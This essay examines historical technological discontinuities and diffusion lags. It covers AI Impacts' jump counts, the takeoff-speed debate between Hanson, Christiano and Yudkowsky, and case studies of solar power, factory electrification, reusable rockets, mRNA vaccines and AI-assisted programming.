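But the record also doubled between 1900 and 1950, and a researcher might think steady doubling describes cranes better than steady addition. At that rate, going from 20 tonnes to 80 takes two doublings, or 100 years, so the discontinuity shrinks to 95 years. The choice of period matters too. If the best crane of 1940 lifted 16 tonnes, progress had recently sped up, and the ten years before 1950 may be a better guide than the full fifty.

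| Period used for the earlier trend | Steady addition | Steady percentage growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 to 1950 (10 to 20 tonnes) | 295 years | 95 years |
| 1940 to 1950 (16 to 20 tonnes) | 145 years | 57 years |

A jump on one metric can be absent from another. If a new crane lifts four times as much as the old one but also costs four times as much, a builder gets the same lifting capacity for each pound spent.

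Subtracting the elapsed years also has the odd result that the method finds no discontinuity when a record stands for a century and someone then makes up all the expected progress in a day.

These choices greatly affect the result for the *Great Eastern*, a steamship that Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed in the 1850s. It seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If the trend is taken to be steady growth in the Royal Navy's largest warships, the ship was about 400 years early. But the warships' growth had been accelerating, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Katja Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that this figure could hardly have been larger, because the curve would have reached any size, however large, within about that many years.

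### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts (2019) gathered about ninety suggested cases by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. The researchers had not finished investigating about fifty of these. The published results cover 38 trends in about 21 areas, though Grace's post also gives the number of trends as 37.

For each new record, a researcher chose the line or curve that seemed to fit the earlier data best. If those data were sparse or erratic, a record far from the curve might not mean much. A researcher therefore also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and the group called such jumps robust.

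Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century of progress, and five produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 produced jumps in trends too unclear for the jumps to be remarkable.

| Event | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
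| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of span | over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
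| Yttrium superconductor, 1987 | superconducting temperature | 140 |

The flight of 1919 shows how steady progress can produce a jump. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed the Atlantic in about 16 hours in a modified bomber, at around four times the speed of the fastest liners. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but this did not affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly far enough. Grace calculates that if the Wrights' first machine could have crossed in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

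The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 was a huge advance, but only for short messages. Ships took more than a week to carry a message from New York to London, while the cable could send 98 words in 16 hours. At that speed, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable failed after about a month, and nobody completed a working replacement for eight years.

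The German army used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from about 120 kilometres away, sending shells about 42 kilometres into the air. The gun was inaccurate, fired a small payload and wore out its barrels quickly. Its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

The gun fits a wider pattern. Sixteen of the trends concern product features, such as the size of a ship, that people may value but that are not the main point of the product. These trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Building a very large ship is easier than building one that makes money, and the *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years.

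Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvins a year, then began rising by 5.7 kelvins a year. If this pattern holds, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress, though Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking.

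Several celebrated inventions caused little or no break in the measured trends. Penicillin produced no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. AlexNet, the 2012 program that led many researchers to take up neural networks, was less than ten years ahead of the short earlier trend in image recognition.

The events that overturned assumptions about what was feasible were often not the ones that broke trends. The Wrights' 1903 flight refuted Newcomb but is not on the list. The Zurich superconductor of 1986 passed a limit many physicists believed in, but was only 26 years ahead of the temperature trend. The yttrium compound a year later was 140 years ahead, but by then physicists knew that copper oxides could superconduct at surprisingly high temperatures.

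### Objections to the count

AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its sample exaggerates how common they are. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large and robust discontinuity. The group offers this as a loose upper limit for similar trends, not as an estimate for technology in general. The limit is imperfect because the researchers studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

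Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher, tried to avoid this bias by surveying 50 technologies that he considered roughly random. He judged that 12 of them, or 24 per cent, probably had a big discontinuity, and put the lower end of his range at 8 per cent. He classified them from their histories without measuring a trend for each, so his figures depend heavily on his judgment. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* reports that the AI researcher Rohin Shah thought the starting estimate for AI should be lower, perhaps 5 per cent.

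These percentages concern whether a technology ever had a jump, and the chance of one in any given year is much smaller. AI Impacts found that trends averaged one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years. These discontinuities accounted for about 14 per cent of total progress in the average trend.

Old data are another weakness. Two little-known cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, but the researchers may not know about earlier machines. The figures for book production come at intervals of fifty or a hundred years, so a point can easily be a century off the curve. The test for robustness removes many such cases and leaves only 20 of the 88 discontinuities the group measured, but the test is itself a matter of opinion. Grace expects many small errors in the data but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than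 three of the ten main events.

A more basic objection is that a smooth curve may not show how abruptly people's lives change. The number of people infected in an epidemic can follow a smooth curve while hospitals go from normal to overwhelmed in two weeks. Nineteenth-century European warships improved over decades, but a country that had never seen one faced all of that improvement at once. A researcher who searches hard enough in hindsight can also find some measure that rises smoothly through almost any upheaval.

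The ten events partly answer this objection, because several of them come from measures of what people could do. Aircraft speeds rose fairly smoothly from 1903 to 1919, but the time needed to cross the Atlantic, which the study also measured, dropped abruptly. Whether a breakthrough counts as a jump still depends on the measure. The atomic bomb was a jump of about 7,000 years in energy per weight but no clear improvement in energy per dollar. Weight mattered to a general who needed one aeroplane to destroy a city, while a treasury official might have cared more about cost. A claim about discontinuities should therefore name the measure and explain why it matters.

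### The argument about AI

AI Impacts gathered this evidence to help settle a dispute that Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces to 2008. That year Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, debated whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

Hanson thinks a breakthrough is very unlikely to break a trend. He argues in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances, which different groups make and others copy. He accepts some exceptions, such as nuclear weapons. But he thinks a single AI success, like a single unusually large earthquake, should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often such events occur.

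In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself, so if many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as valuable, someone will make it first. Before there is an AI that can transform the world in months, there should therefore be a weaker one that transforms it over several years.

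Yudkowsky replied in September 2021, in an exchange he and Christiano later published. He granted that an earlier, slightly worse version nearly always exists, but denied that it must have nearly as much effect. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the brain machinery of humans but far less than 10 per cent of humans' effect on the world.

Yudkowsky also used the example of a nuclear reactor. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, the number of neutrons falls by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations. If the multiplier is 1.001, the number rises by about the same factor. The multiplier, which engineers control, differs by only 0.2 per cent between the two reactors. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that can improve itself may cross a similar threshold.

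Christiano answered that thresholds seldom matter so much in large industries. In a conversation a week later, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed whether advanced AI would be more like an invention or an established industry. Christiano said that new inventions can improve abruptly, but they usually start out too poor to have much effect. By the time they are important, many firms are spending heavily on them and the easy gains are gone. Aeroplanes, for example, had to become much better before they mattered. Christiano regarded nuclear weapons as the most extreme plausible case, and asked for another technology with an equally sudden effect.

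They also disagreed about Go, the board game at which DeepMind's programs beat the best human players. Christiano estimated that the strongest of these programs was about 3,200 rating points above the best program of 2012. Earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year, so DeepMind's had made 16 years of progress in about five, which put it 11 years ahead of the trend. After adjusting for faster computers and for flaws in the ratings, he settled on about ten years, which is AI Impacts' threshold. Christiano thought a jump this large was possible because so few people had worked seriously on Go. Yudkowsky suspected that people could always find a scale on which the jump looked small. Christiano replied that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before DeepMind's success.

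The historical study partly supports both sides. Large jumps were uncommon and most often affected features that were not a product's main purpose, as Christiano would expect. But jumps such as the first Atlantic flight came from crossing thresholds, as Yudkowsky would expect, and gradual progress before the threshold gave little protection from a sudden change after it.

### What would change their minds

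Hanson has named two kinds of evidence that would count against his view, a second big jump in AI soon after the first and an unusual pattern of citations. In most research fields, citations are spread among papers in nearly the same uneven way. If progress in machine learning came in larger lumps than progress elsewhere, Hanson would expect a few of its papers to receive an unusually large share of citations.

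Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the usual rate. A one-year doubling without the slower one before it would count against him, though he gave that outcome a probability of about 30 per cent. A four-year doubling that came first would count against Yudkowsky. He thought this very unlikely, partly because he expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep AI from greatly affecting the economy until it could bypass them.

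Neither doubling has happened, and tests that might give an answer sooner have been hard to find. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records two forecasts of whether an AI would be capable of a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano put the chance below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano conceded the bet.

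Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted the two equally could now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. If no AI had succeeded, Christiano's weight relative to Yudkowsky's would have grown by a factor of only about 1.1. But Christiano warned that neither of them had thought about the olympiad very carefully.

The result was also weak evidence of a jump. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder. A Google DeepMind system had missed gold by one point the year before. AI had improved faster than either man thought likely, but the bet did not test whether the improvement was abrupt.

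### AI's record in 2025 and 2026

The best-known measure of general progress comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of software task that a model completes about half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, along a fairly smooth curve. *METR time horizons now 10x year* points to a faster pace since 2024. A tenfold increase each year would mean doubling about every 3.6 months.

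Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, may have jumped ahead of even this faster trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates the size of the jump but stresses that the numbers are extremely uncertain. Taken at face value, they imply a discontinuity of about half a year.

That sounds trivial beside the *Great Eastern* partly because discontinuities are measured in years of progress at the previous rate. When a quantity doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, or a factor of roughly 145,000. If one model could do one-hour tasks, its successor would have to do tasks that take a person about 70 working years to count as a ten-year discontinuity. AI could change the world abruptly several times without meeting this standard, so the absence of a ten-year jump is poor evidence that Christiano and Hanson are right.

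AI's recent results in mathematics are hard to measure this way. AI had settled hardly any famous open problems before 2026, and then it settled several within months. A count that starts at zero has no earlier rate of progress to compare with. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes such cases, because every measure that starts at zero must eventually leave it. Yet this was the change that mattered to the mathematicians who worked on those problems. It looks much like the thresholds Yudkowsky describes, because the models improved steadily but produced few important proofs until they were good enough to produce many.

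The same results also support Hanson's doubt that a single project would pull far ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis on the same day, and each independently found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. If one had been far ahead, the other should not have been able to match it so quickly. So far, AI's abilities have crossed some thresholds suddenly, but at more than one company at about the same time.

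### Solar power, a surprise without a jump

Forecasters can also be badly wrong about a trend that never breaks. For decades, many energy planners assumed that solar power would remain too expensive to compete with fossil fuels. Manufacturers proved them wrong through many improvements rather than a single demonstration. They built larger factories, used less silicon, made more efficient cells and learned from experience, while subsidies in Germany and elsewhere gave them a growing market.

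For a 2022 paper in *Joule*, Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from large models of energy and the economy. They averaged 2.6 per cent a year, and none reached 6 per cent. The cost actually fell by about 15 per cent a year. At the average projected rate, an installation that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020, but it cost about $20. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, also repeatedly projected that prices would fall more slowly than they did.

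The price of solar panels stayed close to its own past trend but fell far below the forecasts. Panels had become about 10 per cent cheaper a year over the previous few decades. Compared with that trend, a fall of 15 per cent is about a year and a half of progress in one year, a jump of about six months. Compared with the models' average projection, each year brought about six years of progress, and the decade brought about 62.

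Way and colleagues particularly criticise the floor costs in many models as a cause of the error. A floor cost is a price below which the modellers assumed solar power could not fall, and actual prices fell below several of these floors. Such a floor is an assumption about what is feasible, and it can stay in a model for years because nobody has to defend it until the price gets close.

A simple rule would have done better than the models. In the 1930s the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubled. For solar panels the figure is about 20 per cent. Global solar capacity grew from about 40 to over 700 gigawatts between 2010 and 2020, a little more than four doublings, so the rule implies that costs should have fallen by about 60 per cent. That is less than the actual 80 per cent, but much closer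 to it than the models' average of 23 per cent. To use the rule in 2010, however, a forecaster would also have had to predict how much solar power people would install, and most forecasts of that were too low as well.

Forecasters can also sometimes predict a real jump. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it needs a very high speed to cross an ocean. Grace puts the minimum for the Atlantic at about 7,000 knots, while the fastest aeroplanes that could then make the crossing flew at a few hundred. Anyone who followed the steady improvement of rockets in the early 1950s could have predicted that the record speed for delivering a weapon across the Atlantic would leap as soon as a rocket had the range.

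## From demonstration to industrial use

Bell Laboratories demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954. Satellite builders were using the cells by 1958, because batteries alone soon ran flat in orbit and a longer-lasting power source was worth almost any price. Solar farms could not compete with new coal and gas plants until the 2010s, and in 2024 solar panels still produced only about 7 per cent of the world's electricity.

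People often disagree about when a technology arrived because some mean the date it was first demonstrated, others the date it became economical, and others the date it came into general use. When it becomes economical also depends on the buyer, as it did for satellites and power companies.

Before a demonstrated technology can become profitable, producers usually have to make it cheaper, and someone may have to invent other things it needs. High-temperature superconductors have spent most of their history at this stage. Even after a technology becomes profitable, buyers may have to reorganise their work, replace equipment that still functions and satisfy regulators.

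### Electric motors in factories

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied in a 1990 paper that electricity had been just as disappointing at the same age. David's figures, cited in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), show that only 3 per cent of American homes used electric lighting at the turn of the century, about twenty years after the invention of the light bulb. Electric motors then supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery.

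Manufacturers probably first used electric motors in 1883, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). The table combines his figures with those in David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) and David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003).

| Year | Electric share of power capacity for driving American factory machinery |
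|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% |
| 1899 | just under 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | 78% |

A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine, which turned long metal shafts under the ceilings. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. The first factory owners to switch to electricity mostly replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts.

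In the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so they could stop one group without stopping the others. A few put a motor on every machine, an arrangement called unit drive. Most engineers advised against unit drive except for the largest machines. Each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with shared motors.

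Savings on fuel could not justify that expense. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but Devine puts energy at only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of production, so the saving was less than 1 per cent of that cost. The large gains came from redesigning the factory. Without the shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put up light, single-storey buildings. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that output often rose by 20 to 30 per cent or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

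David's main explanation for the delay is that owners could not profitably replace old factories that still worked. Suppose a steam factory costs 90 a year to run and an electric one costs 70, and paying for the building and machines of either adds 30 a year. Someone starting a business would choose the electric factory, which costs 100 a year in total rather than 120. But an owner who has already paid for a steam factory compares 90 with 100 and keeps it. Owners who wanted to build also needed architects and engineers who knew how to lay out an electric factory, and it took many projects to train enough of them.

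Electricity was also slow to become cheap. Its real price fell by 1.3 per cent a year from 1892 to 1902, by 6.8 per cent a year over the next decade and by 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920. David and Wright attribute part of this to regulation. Utilities largely escaped the control of town governments, which helped them raise money for large power stations and regional networks.

For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output had grown by less than 1 per cent a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year. David notes that a cost-saving technology should have its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it has passed the halfway mark. To see why, suppose the new method cuts unit costs by a fraction *g*, and factories use it for a share *s* of their output. Average cost, relative to the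 old method, is 1 − *gs*, and it falls at a rate of

*g*(d*s*/d*t*) / (1 − *gs*).

If *s* follows the usual S-shaped curve, it rises fastest at 50 per cent. The denominator is still shrinking then, so productivity growth peaks slightly later. With a saving of 30 per cent, the peak comes when *s* is about 54 per cent. American factories passed the halfway mark in about 1919, just as the surge began.

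David warned that such a match could be a coincidence, and he and Wright think that motors explain only part of the surge. Employers had another reason to reorganise because mass immigration from Europe had ended and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. A forecaster who expects computers or AI to take forty years because motors did is also assuming that something will have an effect similar to that of the First World War and the American immigration laws of the 1920s.

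### How long technologies take to reach other countries

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn have estimated adoption lags for many technologies at once. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. Comin and Hobijn seldom have a record of the arrival, so they infer its date from the shape of the growth curve. Use rises steeply when a technology is new to a country and then settles towards a steadier rate, so a sharp bend in the curve suggests a recent arrival.

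Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention. The published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), gives 45 years. The standard deviation in the earlier version was 39 years, so the average is a poor guide to any single case. Differences between technologies accounted for 54 per cent of the variance in these lags, and differences between countries for 18 per cent.

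The lags have shortened. Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies had spread faster throughout the two centuries they studied, so the trend began long before the internet. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) adds recent digital and renewable energy technologies, for a total of 31, and estimates an average lag of 50 years for technologies from before 1950 and 15 years for those from after 2000.

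That comparison probably exaggerates how much adoption lags have shortened. No country can yet have taken fifty years to adopt a technology invented in 2005, and the slowest countries may not have started. This problem hardly affects comparisons among nineteenth-century technologies, though, and lags were already getting shorter then.

Technologies also arrive in a country long before they are in general use. A country's first few telephones count as an arrival even if only ministers have them. Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they use them. They attribute the widening income gap of the twentieth century to this difference in use, according to their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?*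 (2018). Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones, although they see signs of catching up for technologies dating from after 2000.

### Reusable rockets

On 21 December 2015 SpaceX launched eleven satellites on a Falcon 9 rocket and landed its booster, the large first stage, upright at Cape Canaveral. Engineers already had some reason to think this was possible. The experimental DC-X rocket had taken off and landed vertically in the 1990s. A month before SpaceX's landing, Blue Origin had landed New Shepard, a smaller rocket that reaches space but not orbit.

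SpaceX's rivals mainly doubted that reusing rockets would save money. In 2013 Richard Bowles, an executive at the European launch company Arianespace, called both reusability and the low prices SpaceX hoped to charge a dream. The Space Shuttle was a discouraging precedent, because NASA had reused most of it and still spent far more per flight than planned. In December 2014 European governments chose a single-use design for their next large rocket, Ariane 6. The following April SpaceX's main American rival, United Launch Alliance (ULA), announced the Vulcan rocket. ULA planned eventually to recover only the engines, the most expensive part of the booster.

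Informed people could disagree about whether reusing boosters saves money because the answer depends on the cost of refurbishment and the loss of cargo capacity. A reusable booster has to save fuel for its landing, so the rocket carries less cargo. Suppose a throwaway rocket costs 50, including 30 for the booster, and landing the booster reduces the cargo by 30 per cent. If refurbishment costs 3 each time, the reusable rocket is cheaper per tonne once a booster has flown three times. If refurbishment costs 12, it breaks even at six flights. With a 40 per cent loss of cargo and refurbishment at 9, it breaks even at 21. As late as 2020, ULA's chief executive, Tory Bruno, put the break-even point at about ten flights, while Elon Musk of SpaceX put it at two or three.

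The landing did not settle this question because it did not show how much refurbishment would cost. SpaceX first reused a booster in March 2017 and said that preparing it had cost less than half as much as building a new one. Outsiders could not check this claim from the advertised price of a Falcon 9 launch, which was about $62 million in 2016 and $67 million in 2022.

Reuse also requires frequent launches to make economic sense. A company that flies ten times a year and uses each booster ten times needs only one new booster a year, but it still has to keep a factory and its staff. Alain Charmeau, then head of ArianeGroup, which builds the Ariane rockets, made this objection in 2018. SpaceX increased its launches by becoming its own biggest customer. It began launching its Starlink internet satellites in large numbers in 2019, and by 2025 it was flying Falcon 9 more than 160 times a year.

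Other launch companies embraced reuse at different times. Blue Origin already intended to land the booster of its orbital rocket, New Glenn, which it presented in 2016. Peter Beck of Rocket Lab had said he would eat his hat if his company ever reused a rocket, but in 2019 he announced that it would try to recover boosters. In 2021 he presented a larger reusable rocket and ate some of a hat on camera. At the end of that year, the French government backed a small reusable launcher from ArianeGroup. Blue Origin became the second company to land an orbital booster on 13 November 2025, almost ten years after SpaceX.

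After a Falcon 9 booster landed in December 2015, rivals could not easily add this ability to their existing rockets. An almost empty booster is very light, so it needs little thrust to land. Falcon 9 has nine fairly small engines and can land on one of them. The core of Ariane 6 has a single large engine, and a reusable successor needs a new engine and a new design. Ariane 6 and Vulcan, which their backers had committed to before the 2015 landing, both first flew in 2024 with boosters that could not land.

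### The mRNA vaccines

Vaccines against COVID-19 went from design to widespread use in about a year. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. On 11 February the head of the World Health Organization said that the first vaccine could be ready in 18 months, or by August 2021. In early March Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading infectious disease specialist, expected one to take a year to a year and a half. Many researchers thought even this was optimistic, since the fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years. British regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, and American regulators followed on 11 December. The first authorisation came three to nine months earlier than Fauci had forecast, and about three years earlier than it would have if development had taken as long as it did for mumps.

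An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that cells use to make a viral protein, which trains the immune system to recognise the virus. Designing the vaccines took almost no time because researchers who had worked on related coronaviruses already knew which protein to use and how to hold it in the right shape. Moderna had chosen its sequence by 13 January and gave the first volunteer a dose on 16 March.

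Companies saved more time by overlapping steps they normally take one after another. They planned and started larger trials before the smaller ones had finished, and both Pfizer and Moderna began their final-stage trials on 27 July. They also manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. That is usually a bad bet because most candidates fail, but governments took on much of the risk. The United States paid for much of Moderna's development, and in July it promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. Regulators reviewed results as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.

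The pandemic sped up the trials because infections were common, and researchers can measure protection only after enough participants have fallen ill. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 participants, half of whom received a placebo. By the main analysis, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group had caught COVID-19, which gives an efficacy of 1 − 8/162, or 95 per cent. If the disease had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have needed about ten times as long to record as many cases. To check for side effects, the US Food and Drug Administration still asked for a median of two months of follow-up after the last dose.

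The technology was much older. In 1990 researchers injected mRNA into mice and found that the animals' muscles made the protein it encoded. Researchers then spent decades learning to stop the immune system from attacking the mRNA and finding fatty particles that could carry it into cells. mRNA vaccines reached general use thirty years after the mouse experiment, and only the last stage was fast.

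The success has spread slowly to other diseases. By the end of 2025 regulators had approved mRNA vaccines against only one other virus, RSV, which infects the airways. Moderna's RSV vaccine won American approval in May 2024, a year after two conventional protein vaccines. In June 2025 Moderna reported a large trial in which older adults given its flu vaccine had about 27 per cent fewer cases of flu than those given a standard one. That October its vaccine against cytomegalovirus, a common cause of birth defects, failed in a final-stage trial. A personalised cancer treatment roughly halved the risk of recurrence or death in a mid-stage trial of melanoma patients, but larger trials were still under way. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of mRNA vaccine projects.

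Researchers who can deliver instructions to cells still need to know which protein will give protection. They knew which one to use for the coronavirus in January 2020, but after forty years they are still looking for one that works against HIV. Most other diseases also lack the rapid spread and the government money that shortened the COVID-19 trials.

### Programming with AI

Programmers took up AI much faster than factory owners took up motors. GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, launched its Copilot assistant in June 2022. By the end of 2024, American programmers were using AI to help write about a third of new software functions, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

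Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how this affected output by following more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and comparing those who adopted an AI tool with similar developers from a year earlier. The full set of tools raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by 180 per cent, the number of projects people worked on by 50 per cent and the number of software releases by 30 per cent. The figure for releases excludes autonomous agents because they cannot publish a release themselves.

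The table shows how the gains change between writing code and releasing software. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types, while interactive agents write and edit code alongside them. A pull request is a proposed change that other developers review before it goes into a project.

| Measure | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Interactive agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | – | +741% |
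| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% |

The model treats each stage as a mixture of what arrives from the stage before and human work. If *x* is the amount that arrives, relative to its level before AI, and the human work stays the same, then with Demirer and colleagues' estimates the output is

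*y* = (0.75*x*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The model column starts from the measured rise in lines of code and applies this formula once for each later row. *y* cannot exceed the cube root of 4, about 1.59, however large *x* becomes. Even unlimited free code would raise output at the next stage by only about 59 per cent, because people still have to do their part of the work.

The gain in files is much smaller than the gain in lines of code. Some of that difference may not be a real loss, since AI agents tend to write longer code than necessary. But longer code cannot explain why interactive agents doubled commits and raised releases by only a fifth. Demirer and colleagues attribute this gap to the later work of reviewing changes and preparing releases, which people still mostly did themselves. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer blames ways of working that firms designed before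 AI and have kept, much as the factory owners kept their belts after buying a motor.

The gains shrank further after release. Developers were adding about 100,000 new apps a month to Apple's App Store by April 2026, up from between 30,000 and 50,000 before early 2025. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat from 2024 to 2025, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. It is unclear from the data whether the extra apps are poor or people have not found them yet. The study also leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

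### When the new technology can help with the adaptation

Past lags may be a misleading guide to AI, because AI could help a firm reorganise its work. With electric motors, people had to learn how to redesign the factory themselves. In software, an AI model can review code and write tests as well as produce more code.

The figures for newer tools partly support this objection. Demirer and colleagues measured a 187 per cent rise in files changed with interactive agents, whereas the model would predict 58 per cent if the agents had helped only with writing code. Autonomous agents added 72 per cent to pull requests but only 34 per cent to commits, probably because they can prepare a whole pull request on their own. Demirer and colleagues accept that the gap between code and releases may narrow as the tools take over later stages.

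How far AI narrows the gap between demonstration and industrial use depends on which delays remain. If AI does everything except the final review, the pace of human reviewers still limits how much software comes out. Other delays come from waiting, or from decisions nobody has a reason to change, such as keeping a factory that is already paid for. Moderna chose its vaccine sequence within two days of the genome's publication, so choosing it instantly would have saved at most two days out of about eleven months.

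## How forecasters and markets revise their expectations

People often change their expectations of a technology years before most of its eventual users have it. Researchers can measure the change by repeating a survey, collecting dated probability forecasts, or watching asset prices around an event.

If a repeated survey reaches different people each time, a change in the average does not prove that anyone has changed their mind. Asking the same people again can show how their opinions changed, but not whether they became more accurate. Researchers can check the accuracy of dated forecasts once the dates have passed, but they need many forecasts, because an event with a 5 per cent chance sometimes happens. Asset prices change within minutes and come from people with money at stake, but a price reflects many beliefs at once, and other news also affects it.

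### Asking experts for a date

AI Impacts, the group that counted discontinuities, also runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. It asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. In October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers the same question. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports a new date of 2047. This was 13 years earlier than the previous year's estimate, which had itself moved only one year since 2016. The date for a 10 per cent chance moved much less, from 2029 to 2027.

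The wording of the question affected the answers more than the year it was asked. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the combined answer was 2116, compared with 2164 a year earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains why the date for occupations is later than the date for tasks by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. But researchers told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so consistent answers would not put occupations 69 years later than tasks.

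Analysts also have to turn the answers into a single date. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that they fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgment. If a respondent gives probabilities of 5, 10 and 30 per cent for three future years, analysts have to take the year for 50 per cent from the curve.

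Most of the people who answered the 2023 survey had not answered the 2022 one. An earlier study, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), did survey the same people twice. When researchers from the 2016 survey answered again in late 2019, their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant.

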